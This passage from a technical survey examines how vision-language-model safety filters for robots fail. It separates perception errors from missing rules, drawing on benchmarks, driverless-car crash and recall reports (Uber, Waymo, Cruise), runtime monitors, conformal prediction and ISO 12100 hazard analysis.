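None of these benchmarks tests robot safety, but their method would be easy to apply to it. In the kitchen counter example, a stronger model would describe the scene without being told that the topic was safety, and the robot's model would write limits from that description. The stronger model has only the same picture, so it can't get the pan's temperature directly, as the simulator can. In the reverse test, the stronger model would write limits from the robot model's description. If a rule about the pan appeared only in this test, the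 robot's model had described the scene well enough but lacked the rule.

The distinction also affects which fix is likely to work. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, tended to help less on benchmarks where better perception could fix more of the failures. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't indicate whether the model looked in the wrong place. When they added an objective that directly trains which parts of the image the model attends to, Qwen3-VL 4B's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 57.0 to 59.5.

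### Facts that the picture only implies

Someone who sees a pan lifted off a lit stove knows the pan is hot, although they can't see its temperature. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference with 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, answered 53.6% correctly.

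The team sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models into eleven causes and three families. Perception failures made up 53%. Another 41% were failures of what they call latent inference, which concerns facts the image doesn't show, such as hidden quantities, earlier events and people's motives. Only 5% were reasoning failures, where a model had the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion.

Latent inference is a useful third category for the hot pan, between misreading a scene and lacking a rule. Suppose the robot's model would write a good rule for hot pans but doesn't infer that this pan is hot. If the camera recorded someone taking it off the stove, the evidence was in the images, and the failure is a perception error. If the robot arrived a minute later and found the pan on the counter, its heat is an unsensed property. The classification therefore depends on when the camera started recording.

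However, about half of the 41% attributed to inference (21% of all failures) comes from "missed cue", in which the model overlooks a decisive visual detail. Another researcher could easily classify these as perception failures, which would change the split to about 74% perception and 20% inference.

Guo and colleagues removed every question that a sharp close-up would answer, so "perception error" here mostly means misjudging the identity, orientation, size or distance of something visible. For example, a model may treat two things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space. A robot that did this might mistake a towel well in front of the pan for one over it. Filters that use a depth camera are partly protected from this mistake.

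Letting models crop, zoom and re-examine the material with software tools reduced total failures from 944 to 759 and missed cues from 154 to 110. But errors from reading overlap as depth barely changed, from 102 to 101.

Different models also tended to fail for the same reason. On questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. This suggests that using one model to catch another's omissions may not work well. The figure may overstate the problem, because wrong answers to a question about parking spaces, for example, are likely to involve mistakes about size whichever model gives them, and two models with the same cause of failure can still give different answers. But in a safety filter, two different wrong answers about the pan could both leave it without a limit.

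### One pan under four definitions

The four studies would record the same mistake differently. The table takes a model that leaves the hot pan without a limit, and distinguishes whether its written answer mentions the pan:

| Study | The answer never mentions the pan | The answer mentions the pan but calls it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Torres-Fonseca and colleagues | Perception error | Lack of physical common sense |
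| Pu and colleagues | Visual omission | No matching label |
| Yang and colleagues | Depends on which help corrects it | Depends on which help corrects it |
| Guo and colleagues | Missed cue, counted as inference | Probably inference, since heat isn't visible |

The second row has a gap because Pu and colleagues list hot surfaces among the physical dangers, and their reasoning label applies only to hidden or future dangers. If an annotator rated the pan's heat as hidden instead, a model that mentioned the pan but called it safe would have a reasoning deficit, and a model that never mentioned the pan would fit neither label.

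The percentages in the two studies differ partly because failures are defined differently in each. Perception errors make up 27% of the 162 failures that Torres-Fonseca's team sorted and 53% of the 8,573 in Guo's study. But a third of the failures in Torres-Fonseca's study are cases where the model recognised a hazard and then ignored it, which have no equivalent in Guo's because that test only asks questions. Torres-Fonseca's 7% for missing common sense and Guo's 5% for reasoning also describe different things. If a model sees a spoon in a microwave and doesn't expect sparks, the failure counts as missing common sense in Torres-Fonseca's scheme and would probably count as latent inference in Guo's.

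The studies also used different models. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues and Yang and colleagues diagnosed models from 2025, some small enough to run on a robot, while Guo and colleagues included the strongest systems of September 2026. A robot builder who wants to know why a particular model leaves out the pan would learn more from running it on photographs of her own kitchen, with and without a plain description of what they show, than from any of these averages.

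## Accident and recall reports from driverless cars

Unlike these tests, in which researchers chose the hazards, accident reports can show which hazards a machine meets in ordinary use. Driverless cars provide an unusually detailed record because they store what their sensors picked up, how the software labelled each object, where it predicted the object would go and which manoeuvre it selected. Investigators can use these logs to check whether the software perceived the road correctly when it selected a bad manoeuvre. In the United States, manufacturers must also describe safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if a software update has already fixed them.

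### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The log below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash.

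| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
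| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her about 107 m away. The software then predicted her path from her earlier positions and a goal that depended on her label. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software didn't predict that she would be in the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

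Uber's rules also did not cover people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the system would not have assigned even a correctly labelled pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

The two errors can be compared by correcting each one separately, as in the kitchen. If the software had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it would have kept her earlier positions and, according to the NTSB, might have predicted from her movement that she would cross. The correct label alone might have prevented the crash. If the labels had stayed the same, a rule that pedestrians may cross anywhere would not have helped, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. By this comparison, the perception error mattered more. In one passage, however, the investigators say the software never recognised her as a pedestrian partly because it lacked this rule. If they are right, adding the rule would have corrected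 the label too.

The discarded positions are harder to classify. The software misjudged her movement even though the sensors showed her crossing the road, which makes this a perception error. But it did so because engineers had designed it to discard her earlier positions, and it could have kept them without better sensors.

The software had detected by 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Under Uber's rules, which were meant to avoid needless hard braking after false alarms, it then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It did not alert her to the delay. After that second, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming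 a television show. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

This last part is a specification error. The software still had the wrong label, but it had detected something in the way, and the rule did not account for the harm that a slower impact would have avoided. By a rough calculation, braking within the design's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later let the brakes engage more abruptly, which would have reduced it to between 20 and 25 mph. Both figures assume no delay in the brakes.

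Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere, to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Volvo's system now stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber had made all the changes by then, and the labelling had also improved, so the simulation can't show which change would have been enough on its own.

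The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal fault. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test there. In December 2018, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph.

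People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, a hazard the software's rules left out. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training prepared them for it. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. An engineer could have found the gap before a crash by comparing the operators' training course with the software's list of pedestrian goals.

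### A utility pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
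- The car's perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The low score looks like the missing pan rule, since the software apparently detected a solid object but gave little weight to hitting it. But Waymo's report doesn't define the score and lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". It could have been a perception error, if the software misclassified the pole as something soft, such as a bush. It could also have been a specification error, if the software classified the pole correctly but engineers had set the score for poles too low. Or a neural network may have produced the score directly from the sensor data without first classifying the object, in which case engineers would have to look for the rule in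 the network's training examples.

An engineer with access to the software could tell the first two possibilities apart by supplying the label "wooden utility pole" and checking whether the score stayed low. The sensors don't measure how hard a pole is, just as an ordinary camera doesn't measure a pan's temperature. But nearly all utility poles are hard, so the correct label would be enough to set a high score.

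The map error was a separate fault. Waymo writes that it updated the map to meet the company's specifications near poles, which implies that a suitable rule for drawing road edges already existed and that the map didn't follow it. In the requirements formula D, S ⊢ R, one of the facts in D was false. The crash required all four conditions, so either a correct score or a correct map would have prevented it, and Waymo repaired both.

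The robot-car safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suspects that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. He thinks the failure came from pulling over at a spot that the map wrongly showed as safe. He also asks how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. His question assumes that poles in general had a low score, which would make this a specification error. Waymo's recall report mentions only the score of "the object", so it doesn't support calling this a clear specification error.

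The recall covered 672 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The company had finished updating them by 6 June, four days before it filed the report. The acknowledgement from NHTSA (2024) describes the defect as a possible failure to avoid a pole or similar object. Readers can't tell from that summary alone whether perception, a rule or the map was at fault.

### A side impact that was really a frontal one

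Cruise (2024) commissioned and released two reviews of an accident in San Francisco. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner GM. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted.

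On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car's software had tracked the Nissan and the woman correctly. It had checked whether either would enter the car's path, but not whether they would collide with each other. Exponent lists the software's failure to anticipate that she might end up in the car's lane as a contributing factor. But it also calculates that, to avoid hitting her, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, at about the moment she landed in its lane, and concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

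The car began braking 0.25 seconds before the impact, hit her at about 18.6 mph and came to a stop. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m and reaching 7.7 mph.

The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software located her incorrectly and recorded a side impact. Exponent identifies this error as the root cause of the dragging. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

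The software's label for the woman had also become unstable within a second of the Nissan hitting her. Unlike in Tempe, this didn't affect what the car did after the collision, because Cruise's software responded to anything that wasn't a vehicle as if it might be a person. This rule made an exact label unnecessary, but it could not correct an error in position.

If the software had located her correctly, it would have registered a frontal impact and made an emergency stop, so the dragging counts as a perception error under the definition used for the kitchen counter. But a better rule would also have prevented it. If the car had been required to stay still after hitting a person until someone had checked where the person was, the side of the impact would not have mattered. Exponent observes that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.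 Its conclusions list the misjudged position and the mislabelled map as causes, but not the pull-over rule. An engineer who first asked whether that rule was safe could reasonably have listed it first.

One of the car's side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the final stop, but the software did not use this to halt the car. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

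Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, quotes the company's description of the defect: the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This description fits either wrong perception or a wrong rule. Cruise also stated that a car with the update would have stayed still in this accident, but that would be true whether the company had improved the detection of impacts or restricted the pull-over rule.

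The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault, and cited both the driver and the pedestrian. Much of Cruise's trouble came from what it had told the authorities. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators a full video, often over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. It concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

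According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. The Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies still investigating at that point. By the time NHTSA closed its case in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating.

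### School buses and flooded lanes

Two later recall reports separate detection from decision more clearly, although neither includes a log. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reports that some of its cars stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the bus had turned off the lights or retracted the arm.

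The cars must have detected something that required them to stop, so they can't have missed the bus entirely. They may have stopped detecting the lights or determined too early that the bus had finished, which would be a perception error. Waymo also mentions features designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If one of those features made a car move on while it still correctly detected the flashing lights, the fault was in the rules, because the software followed the wrong instruction when two conflicted, even if each was sensible by itself.

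Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the clearest candidate for a specification error. On faster roads, Waymo's cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. This response is too weak even though the software has detected the hazard, so better detection of standing water would not change it.

However, the word "might" leaves room for doubt. Whether a car can cross a flooded lane depends on the water's depth, which may be hard to judge from the surface. A car that mistook deep water for shallow would have made a perception error or lacked a sensor to measure the depth. Even so, the engineers could have written a rule for water of unknown depth. Stopping on a fast road has its own dangers, so "always stop" isn't obviously the right rule. Waymo had applied an interim remedy to all the affected vehicles by the time of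 the filing.

### How far the car cases apply to model-written rules

Engineers, not vision-language models, designed the rules in these cars, which affects both the investigation and the repair. Investigators in Tempe could look up how Uber's software was supposed to treat a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, because the rule was part of a fixed design. When a vision-language model writes the limits while the robot is running, the rule may exist only in the model's answer. An investigator would need the image, the prompt and the exact answer from that moment, and a log of the barrier function's value would not replace them.

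Repairs also carry over less easily in robots than in driverless cars. Waymo could give the same new software and map to all 672 cars. A robot builder can change a model's prompt after an accident with a hot pan, but the model may still omit the pan in another kitchen, or on another attempt in the same kitchen, as CORE's model once omitted the wet-floor sign.

The ways these cars failed carry over to other robots more easily than the fixes do. A filter that deletes the region around a knife whenever the knife's label changes to "tray" repeats Uber's mistake of discarding earlier information about an object. A robot arm that moves away after touching someone could make the injury worse if its estimate of the person's position is wrong, as the Cruise car's was.

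Five cases can't show how common each kind of error is, especially since companies describe the causes in different detail. Crashes are also a small part of companies' logs. During its investigation, NHTSA reviewed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and only five of those conflicts were collisions. Sorting the other 1,108 into misread scenes and missing rules would give a much better idea of how often each occurs than the five collisions can. It would still miss any hazard that neither the software nor the company had recognised as a conflict.

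## Detecting perception errors while the robot runs

A robot has to detect a perception error before its arm moves. Because it has no ground truth to check its reading of the scene against, it can only compare that reading with other evidence, such as a second sensor, its own reading a moment earlier, the model's confidence or another model's output.

### Two sensors that should agree

A depth camera and a radar both measure how far away the knife is. If the camera puts it at 0.7 m and the radar at 0.5 m, and neither is normally wrong by more than 0.05 m, at least one of them has failed. The robot can use the shorter distance or stop, without working out which sensor failed. The check works best with sensors that fail for different reasons, because two identical depth cameras might both misjudge a shiny blade.

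A robot can check a vision-language model against a distance sensor in the same way. The data in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) show how much such a check could catch, though the researchers did not build one. They gave three small open-weight models 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. Each model had to label the current situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came mainly from measured distances. For one robot, "unsafe" meant that the laser scanner had detected something less than 0.35 m in front of it.

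The team tried 96 configurations, combining the three models with two kinds of input and 16 lengths of image history. None recognised more than 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%). The best overall accuracy was 73.4%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%. On the recordings from the robot with the 0.35 m limit, one line of code comparing the laser reading with that limit would find every unsafe frame, because the team used the same comparison to define unsafe frames.

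Even in the half of the configurations that gave the model the laser and motion data along with the images, it recognised almost no unsafe frames. Some of these misses may not be perception errors. The prompt did not include the distance limits, so a model could have read "0.3 m" correctly without knowing that it counted as unsafe. The extra data did help with the milder, potentially unsafe frames. With 32 frames of history, it raised the share of these that Qwen2.5-VL recognised from 30.9% to 50.4%.

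### The pan in infrared

A depth camera and a radar can give the same position for the pan, but neither measures its temperature. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that a surface gives off. In the *Safe-Night VLA* experiments, a bottle of water at about 60 °C and one at about 20 °C looked identical in colour images, but the hot one stood out in the thermal image. With a thermal camera, the pan's heat is no longer an unsensed property, so a wrong temperature reading is a perception error.

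Thermal cameras are likely to misread bare metal. A polished steel pan gives off perhaps a tenth as much infrared as a black surface at the same temperature, and it reflects the cooler room around it. By a rough calculation, a camera that assumes a black surface would show a 180 °C steel pan at about 50 °C. The same camera would show a blackened cast-iron pan at close to its true temperature.

The software also has to assign the heat to the right object. *HEARTH* (2026) had to calibrate two cameras to each other before mapping heat onto each surface in its dataset of 90 objects, which contains colour images, temperatures and three-dimensional shapes. If a robot's cameras slip out of alignment, the software may assign the pan's heat to the chopping board next to it. The robot would then apply a rule about hot objects to the board, which is a grounding error.

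A robot can also measure a temperature correctly but fail to use it when choosing its actions. *Thermo-VLA* (2026) argues that an earlier system integrates temperature poorly into the features that guide the robot's actions, because it converts thermal images to false colour and passes them to a general-purpose image encoder. False colour was enough for *Safe-Night VLA* to tell a hot bottle from a cold one, but judging whether a pan is cool enough for a towel probably requires more precision.

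A second temperature measurement would allow the same cross-check as for distance. *ThermoAct* (2026), the system that *Thermo-VLA* criticises, cites earlier research in which a robot estimated an object's temperature with an infrared camera and then measured it by touch with a gripper sensor. A contact reading of 180 °C would show that the 50 °C figure was false, but the robot would have to put the towel down before touching the object.

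### Flickering labels and low confidence

A monitor can raise an alarm when an object's label changes although nobody has touched it, when a hazard drops out of the detections while still in view, or when a measured distance changes faster than anything in the room could move. The pedestrian's changing labels in Tempe would have set off such an alarm. The filter can then keep the old limit until the new label has lasted for a while. This check misses errors that are the same in every frame, such as when the software always merges a knife with its tray.

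Another approach is to give the model more past frames, but this doesn't help every model. When Farooq and colleagues increased the camera history from 2 to 32 frames, InternVL's accuracy fell from 66% to 54%. Qwen's accuracy was 72% with 2 frames and 73% with 32, and no two history lengths differed significantly.

The model's confidence is another possible signal of a perception error. If the model gives "knife" a probability of 0.50 and "tray" 0.45, for example, the robot could slow down. This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. With camera images alone, the correlation between Qwen's confidence and its correctness was between 0.29 and 0.35, which is useful but modest. InternVL's correlation was about −0.5 with histories of 26 frames or more, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Adding laser and motion data at those lengths changed the correlation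 to about +0.1. Engineers therefore have to retest the confidence signal whenever they change the model or its inputs.

### Vision-language models as judges

A second model can look at the scene and judge whether something has gone wrong. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested eleven vision-language models in this role on 500 simulated frames, half of them failures. Each frame combined a view of the scene with one from the robot's wrist. The prompt gave a rule, such as "avoid the wine bottle", and explained that touching or moving the bottle was a failure, even if the robot did so by pushing another object into it. The simulator's records supplied the correct answers. Because the judges had the rule, their mistakes are mostly evidence about perception. Four of the eleven show the range:

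| Judge | Overall accuracy | Failures detected | Safe frames recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0 32B | 60.6% | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy, but it missed 109 of the 250 failures and raised only 12 false alarms. This is the wrong balance for a safety monitor, because a false alarm makes the arm pause, while a missed failure lets it keep pushing the bottle towards the edge of the table. RoboBrain2.0 errs towards false alarms and would stop the robot in almost two thirds of safe frames, so its users would probably switch it off.

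Failures are much rarer in ordinary work than in this test. If one frame in a hundred showed a failure, labeling every frame "safe" would be 99% accurate. Gemini's overall accuracy would rise to about 95%, but it would still miss 44% of failures.

Showing the judges ten consecutive frames didn't solve the problem. Gemini detected only 37.6% of the sequences that contained a failure. It correctly named the object in the gripper 74.2% of the time and the object closest to the gripper 73.0% of the time. No other model passed 53% on either question. A judge that misidentifies the held object can't reliably detect whether that object is touching the bottle. The researchers' own filter used the simulator's exact distances instead of a judge.

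### Contact, near misses and camera position

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, asked more specifically whether models can tell that a robot's body is touching something. They simulated 2,940 episodes in which a robot and a person share a home, and took 450 short clips for each of two tasks. In the first task, the model classified the robot as currently safe, in contact with its surroundings or in contact with the person. In the second, it predicted whether either kind of contact was about to happen, usually within a second. Some of the safe clips were near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 m of the person without touching them.

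The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Their main score was Macro-F1, which averages over the three possible answers and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best model scores were 56.2 for current contact and 51.2 for early warning, compared with 74.1 and 75.3 for a human expert.

Camera placement explains part of the gap in the second task. The model scored 51.2 using cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, and the expert scored only 59.9 with the same cameras. The expert scored 75.3 with two additional cameras that showed the scene from outside. Those two additional cameras raised the models' early-warning scores by at most 6.4 points. One person supplied all the human answers and saw the outside views second, so practice may explain some of the expert's improvement.

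With all the cameras, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm in 74% of near misses and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 70%, compared with 22% for the expert. Replacing the camera images with a map of the robot's and person's paths cut these false alarms to 34% and 28% respectively, but it made both models worse at recognising contact that was already happening. In the wine-bottle test, GPT-5.5 missed almost half of the failures, so an engineer can't assume that a model that is too cautious in one task will be too cautious in another.

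On average, the models identified 39% of collisions with a person but only 21.5% of collisions with the surroundings. In one collision, a wall filled the arm camera's view, but the model ruled out contact on the grounds that the robot's body was behind the camera. Depth images didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 50.9 on detecting current contact with colour images, 38.3 with depth images and 51.4 with both.

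Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to judge, from real recordings of a robot moving among people, whether the robot was within 1 m of someone. GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time, no better than chance. In 49 of 50 clips, its answer followed from its own estimates of the distance and how it was changing, but those estimates correlated only weakly (0.24) with the motion-capture measurements. GPT-5.5 was applying the rule consistently to wrong distances, so these were perception errors.

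### Warnings that come in time

A correct alarm is useful only if the robot can still stop. Farooq and colleagues examined 86 unsafe events and counted any "potentially unsafe" answer before the event as a warning. They called a warning actionable if it came within a set window ending at the last moment that left enough time to react and brake, with a safety margin. They varied the window from one to five seconds.

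The two configurations with the widest coverage gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events (97.7%). The configuration with the most actionable warnings gave only 19 (22.1%) even with the five-second interval, and nine with the one-second interval. At five seconds, its warnings came too early for 49 of the other events and too late for 11, and it gave no warning for seven.

Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a model that labelled every frame potentially unsafe would warn of every event. One of the two configurations with 97.7% coverage was right on only 54% of all frames. A robot that slowed down at each early warning might spend much of its day moving slowly. The researchers see the early warnings as evidence that the images show danger developing before the unsafe moment, and they may be right.

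### Conformal prediction, step by step

All of these checks need a threshold, such as how low the model's confidence must be before the robot treats a label as doubtful. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing one from labelled examples. For the objects on a kitchen counter, it could work like this:

1. Collect 99 calibration examples, each an object that a person has labelled correctly.
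2. Give each one a score for how badly the model's output fits the correct label. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gave that label, so a knife that the model called "knife" with probability 0.7 scores 0.3.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new object, keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the robot keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.2.
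5. Apply the limits for all the labels kept. An object with probabilities of 0.55 for "tray", 0.35 for "knife" and 0.10 for "spoon" keeps the first two, so the robot treats it as a possible knife.

Step 3 assumes that the new object comes from the same source as the 99 examples. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set of labels includes the correct one at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. A poor model produces longer sets, which cause the robot to take more detours.

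The 90% is an average over all objects. If knives are 5% of the objects, the method could miss every knife and still reach 90%. On a counter with 20 objects, it may omit the correct label for two of them. The rate also varies with which 99 examples the engineer collected, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

The guarantee requires new scenes to resemble the calibration scenes. For example, ninety-nine calibration photographs of knives on wooden boards would be a poor guide to knives on steel trays. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the usual form of this condition, that calibration and test samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Robot data often violate this condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that a robot's successive measurements depend on one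 another, and that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changing surroundings shift the data over time.

Coverage is also measured against the labels people supplied. If they labeled the hot pan "no hazard", the method would keep that answer at the promised rate.

### Monitors with calibrated alarms

Several robot monitors from 2025 and 2026 apply the method to whole runs instead of single objects. The monitor in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) repeatedly calculates a score as the robot works. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the highest score is at or below it in 90% of the calibration runs.

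The guarantee often covers only false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its monitor on successful runs, which limits the probability that a new successful run sets off the alarm. *Foundational World Models* also uses only normal runs. Neither guarantee limits the number of missed failures, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy both. Researchers have to measure detection separately, in tests that include failures. Missed failures were the more dangerous error in the wine-bottle results, so a guarantee for that case would need to limit them instead.

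With few calibration runs, leaving out the small-sample correction (the "+ 1" in step 3) can push the false-alarm rate above its target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which represents the scene as a graph of objects, leaves it out and describes its error level as approximate. With 20 calibration runs and a target of 10%, the correction raises the threshold from the 18th smallest score to the 19th. Without it, false alarms could occur in about 14% of successful runs.

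In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested how their monitor performs when scenes change. The monitor reads the internal state of the robot's control model and estimates the risk that the run will fail. They added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to both the training and calibration data. On a real arm, this raised the monitor's F1 score, averaged over nine alarm settings, from 0.41 to 0.54 with one control model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

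These are real improvements, but more than half of the test runs failed, so a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. The improved monitor scored lower than this constant alarm with the first control model and slightly higher with the second. A constant alarm would be useless in practice because the robot could never finish a task. The added runs also prepare the monitor only for the kinds of change the researchers thought to include.

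### When every check agrees about the pan

Perception checks can all pass while the robot does something dangerous, because they don't detect a missing rule. Suppose that at the counter, the depth camera and the radar agree on the pan's position, and a contact sensor confirms the thermal camera's reading of 180 °C. The label "frying pan" has been steady for a minute with a probability of 0.98, and conformal prediction keeps no other label. The arm's only rule is about the knife, so a second model asked whether the arm is breaking any of its rules correctly answers no, and the towel can still trail across the hot pan.

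Each check compares one reading of the scene with another, and in this case all the readings are right. Better checks could raise CORE's detection probability only for hazards that its model can identify. The second model could instead look for missing rules, but that is a different task from checking perception, and two models that tend to miss the same hazards may both leave out the pan.

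## Finding the hazards that the rules leave out

When a towel held by a robot arm trails across a hot pan, the robot detects no error, because the arm is obeying every limit it has. Evidence that a rule is missing has to come from outside the system, either from someone who asks what could cause harm or from harm that has already happened.

The usual way of measuring failures has the same gap. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes safety as a contract. Whenever the inputs satisfy a set of assumptions A, the output must satisfy a set of guarantees G. The measured failure rate is then

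λ = (inputs that satisfy A but whose output breaks G) / (inputs that satisfy A)

If G covers only knives, a scorched towel adds nothing to the numerator, and it slightly lowers the rate because the run counts as another success. Burton says safety assurance must include an argument that the requirements have no significant gaps, but his paper doesn't develop that argument. Siddique (2026) goes further in *The Competence Shadow* and argues that nobody can verify before deployment that a list of hazards is complete.

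### Cutting, crushing, electricity and heat

Engineers can still search for these hazards systematically, and ISO 12100 is the basic standard for doing so with machinery. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots, reduced its chapter on risk assessment to a single requirement to follow ISO 12100, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026).

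The engineer first sets out the machine's limits, meaning where, when and for what purposes people will use it. She then goes through the types of hazard one by one. ISO 12100 lists heat separately from electrical hazards and from mechanical ones such as cutting and crushing. When she reaches heat, she has to ask what on or near the counter could burn someone. A pan from the stove is an obvious answer, so she would find it even if she had started out worried only about knives.

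Next she estimates the risk. *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) describes a common scheme with three ratings. Burns that leave permanent damage count as serious harm. A person working beside the arm is exposed more often than once every 15 minutes, which counts as frequent. If that person can usually see the towel coming and move away, the harm counts as avoidable. Together, these ratings call for a safety function of performance level d, the second highest of five. A knife that could cause a lasting injury would get the same level, so the scheme gives no reason to guard against the knife and ignore the pan.

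*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies a similar search to each command a robot receives. A language model checks the task, the environment and the user for four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential), which gives a grid of twelve cells. The researchers adapted the categories from ISO 12100 and ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots. The grid probably makes missing hazards easier to notice than a free-form list would, because a reviewer can see an empty cell.

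### Unsafe control actions

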